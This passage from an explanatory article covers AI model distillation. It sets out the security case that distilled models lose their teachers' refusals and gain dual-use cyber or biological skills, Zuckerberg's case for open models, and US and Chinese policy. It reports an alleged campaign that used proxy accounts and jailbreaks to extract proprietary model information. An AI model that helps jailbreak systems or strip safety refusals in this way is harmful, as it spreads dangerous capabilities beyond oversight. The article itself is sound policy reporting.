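or between six and seven times as many as OpenThinker3-7B. At the same efficiency and price, that would be about 160,000 GPU-hours and $330,000, and the provider's own chips would have generated the traces. Export controls have more effect on the pretraining that comes before SFT, the reinforcement learning that follows it, and the cost of serving customers. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's alleged relaying of customer requests would make sense for companies short of chips for that last purpose, though Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish a motive.

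### The security case and the case for open models

The main security argument is that capabilities pass to the student without the teacher's safeguards. A distilled model may comply with harmful requests that its teacher would refuse, since training on even harmless reasoning traces can weaken refusals. OpenAI is most concerned about skills with both good and bad uses. A student that learns from ordinary coding and defensive security work may also get better at attacking computer systems. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation helped a model towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges had little to do with those subjects. If that holds generally, blocking dangerous topics isn't enough to keep those skills from spreading. Anthropic also warns that governments could use such models for military purposes and surveillance, and that releasing them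 openly would put them beyond any one government's control.

Both companies compete with the firms they accuse, and their evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from internal studies. Their argument is also weaker as a case against unauthorised distillation in particular, because a student model trained with permission can lose its refusals just as easily. A developer who wants to restore them needs little data; Yong and Bach needed only 50 safety traces for a small model. Whether a distilled model is safe to release therefore depends largely on what its developer does after distillation. Unauthorised distillation adds to the risk mainly by giving strong capabilities to developers whom the teacher's owner can't hold to any standard.

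Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued the opposite. In a blog post quoted by The Indian Express, he called distillation "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Much of the research on reasoning traces supports his first point. OpenThoughts, *LIMO* and many other open projects needed a teacher model whose traces they could read, often a Chinese one. If US companies hide their traces while Chinese companies publish theirs, researchers everywhere will build on Chinese models.

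Google and OpenAI also face a complaint about double standards, because both trained their models on enormous amounts of text that other people wrote. The Decoder reports their talk of theft with open irony. The complaint is fair as far as copying goes, but it doesn't excuse stolen credit cards or passing on customers' private data.

These positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggests, because a rule against fraudulent access to closed models would still let researchers use open models as teachers. A broad rule against training on any model's outputs would harm open research, and it would be hard to enforce because so much public text now comes from models.

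### US and Chinese policy

The US government has adopted much of the companies' account. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign to distil American models. He said the campaign used tens of thousands of proxy accounts, along with jailbreaks to expose proprietary information, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

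The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA later issued a joint warning. According to eSecurity Planet, they recommend that providers detect distillation broadly, share intelligence with each other, and make targeted changes to a model's responses when they suspect malicious distillation. The last recommendation gives official support to defences such as altered traces, but it also means a provider may quietly send worse answers to customers it wrongly suspects.

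So far, the US has left most enforcement to the companies, which can close accounts but can't otherwise stop a developer in another country. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and resellers exist largely to get around such limits. In November, OpenAI called for closer coordination between developers, the partners who host their models, and governments.

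China says there is nothing to enforce. In its reply, the Ministry of Commerce treats distillation as ordinary development work, and on that view a breach of an American company's terms of use is at most a matter between businesses. The two governments therefore disagree both about the facts and about whether the conduct would be wrong if the facts were proved.
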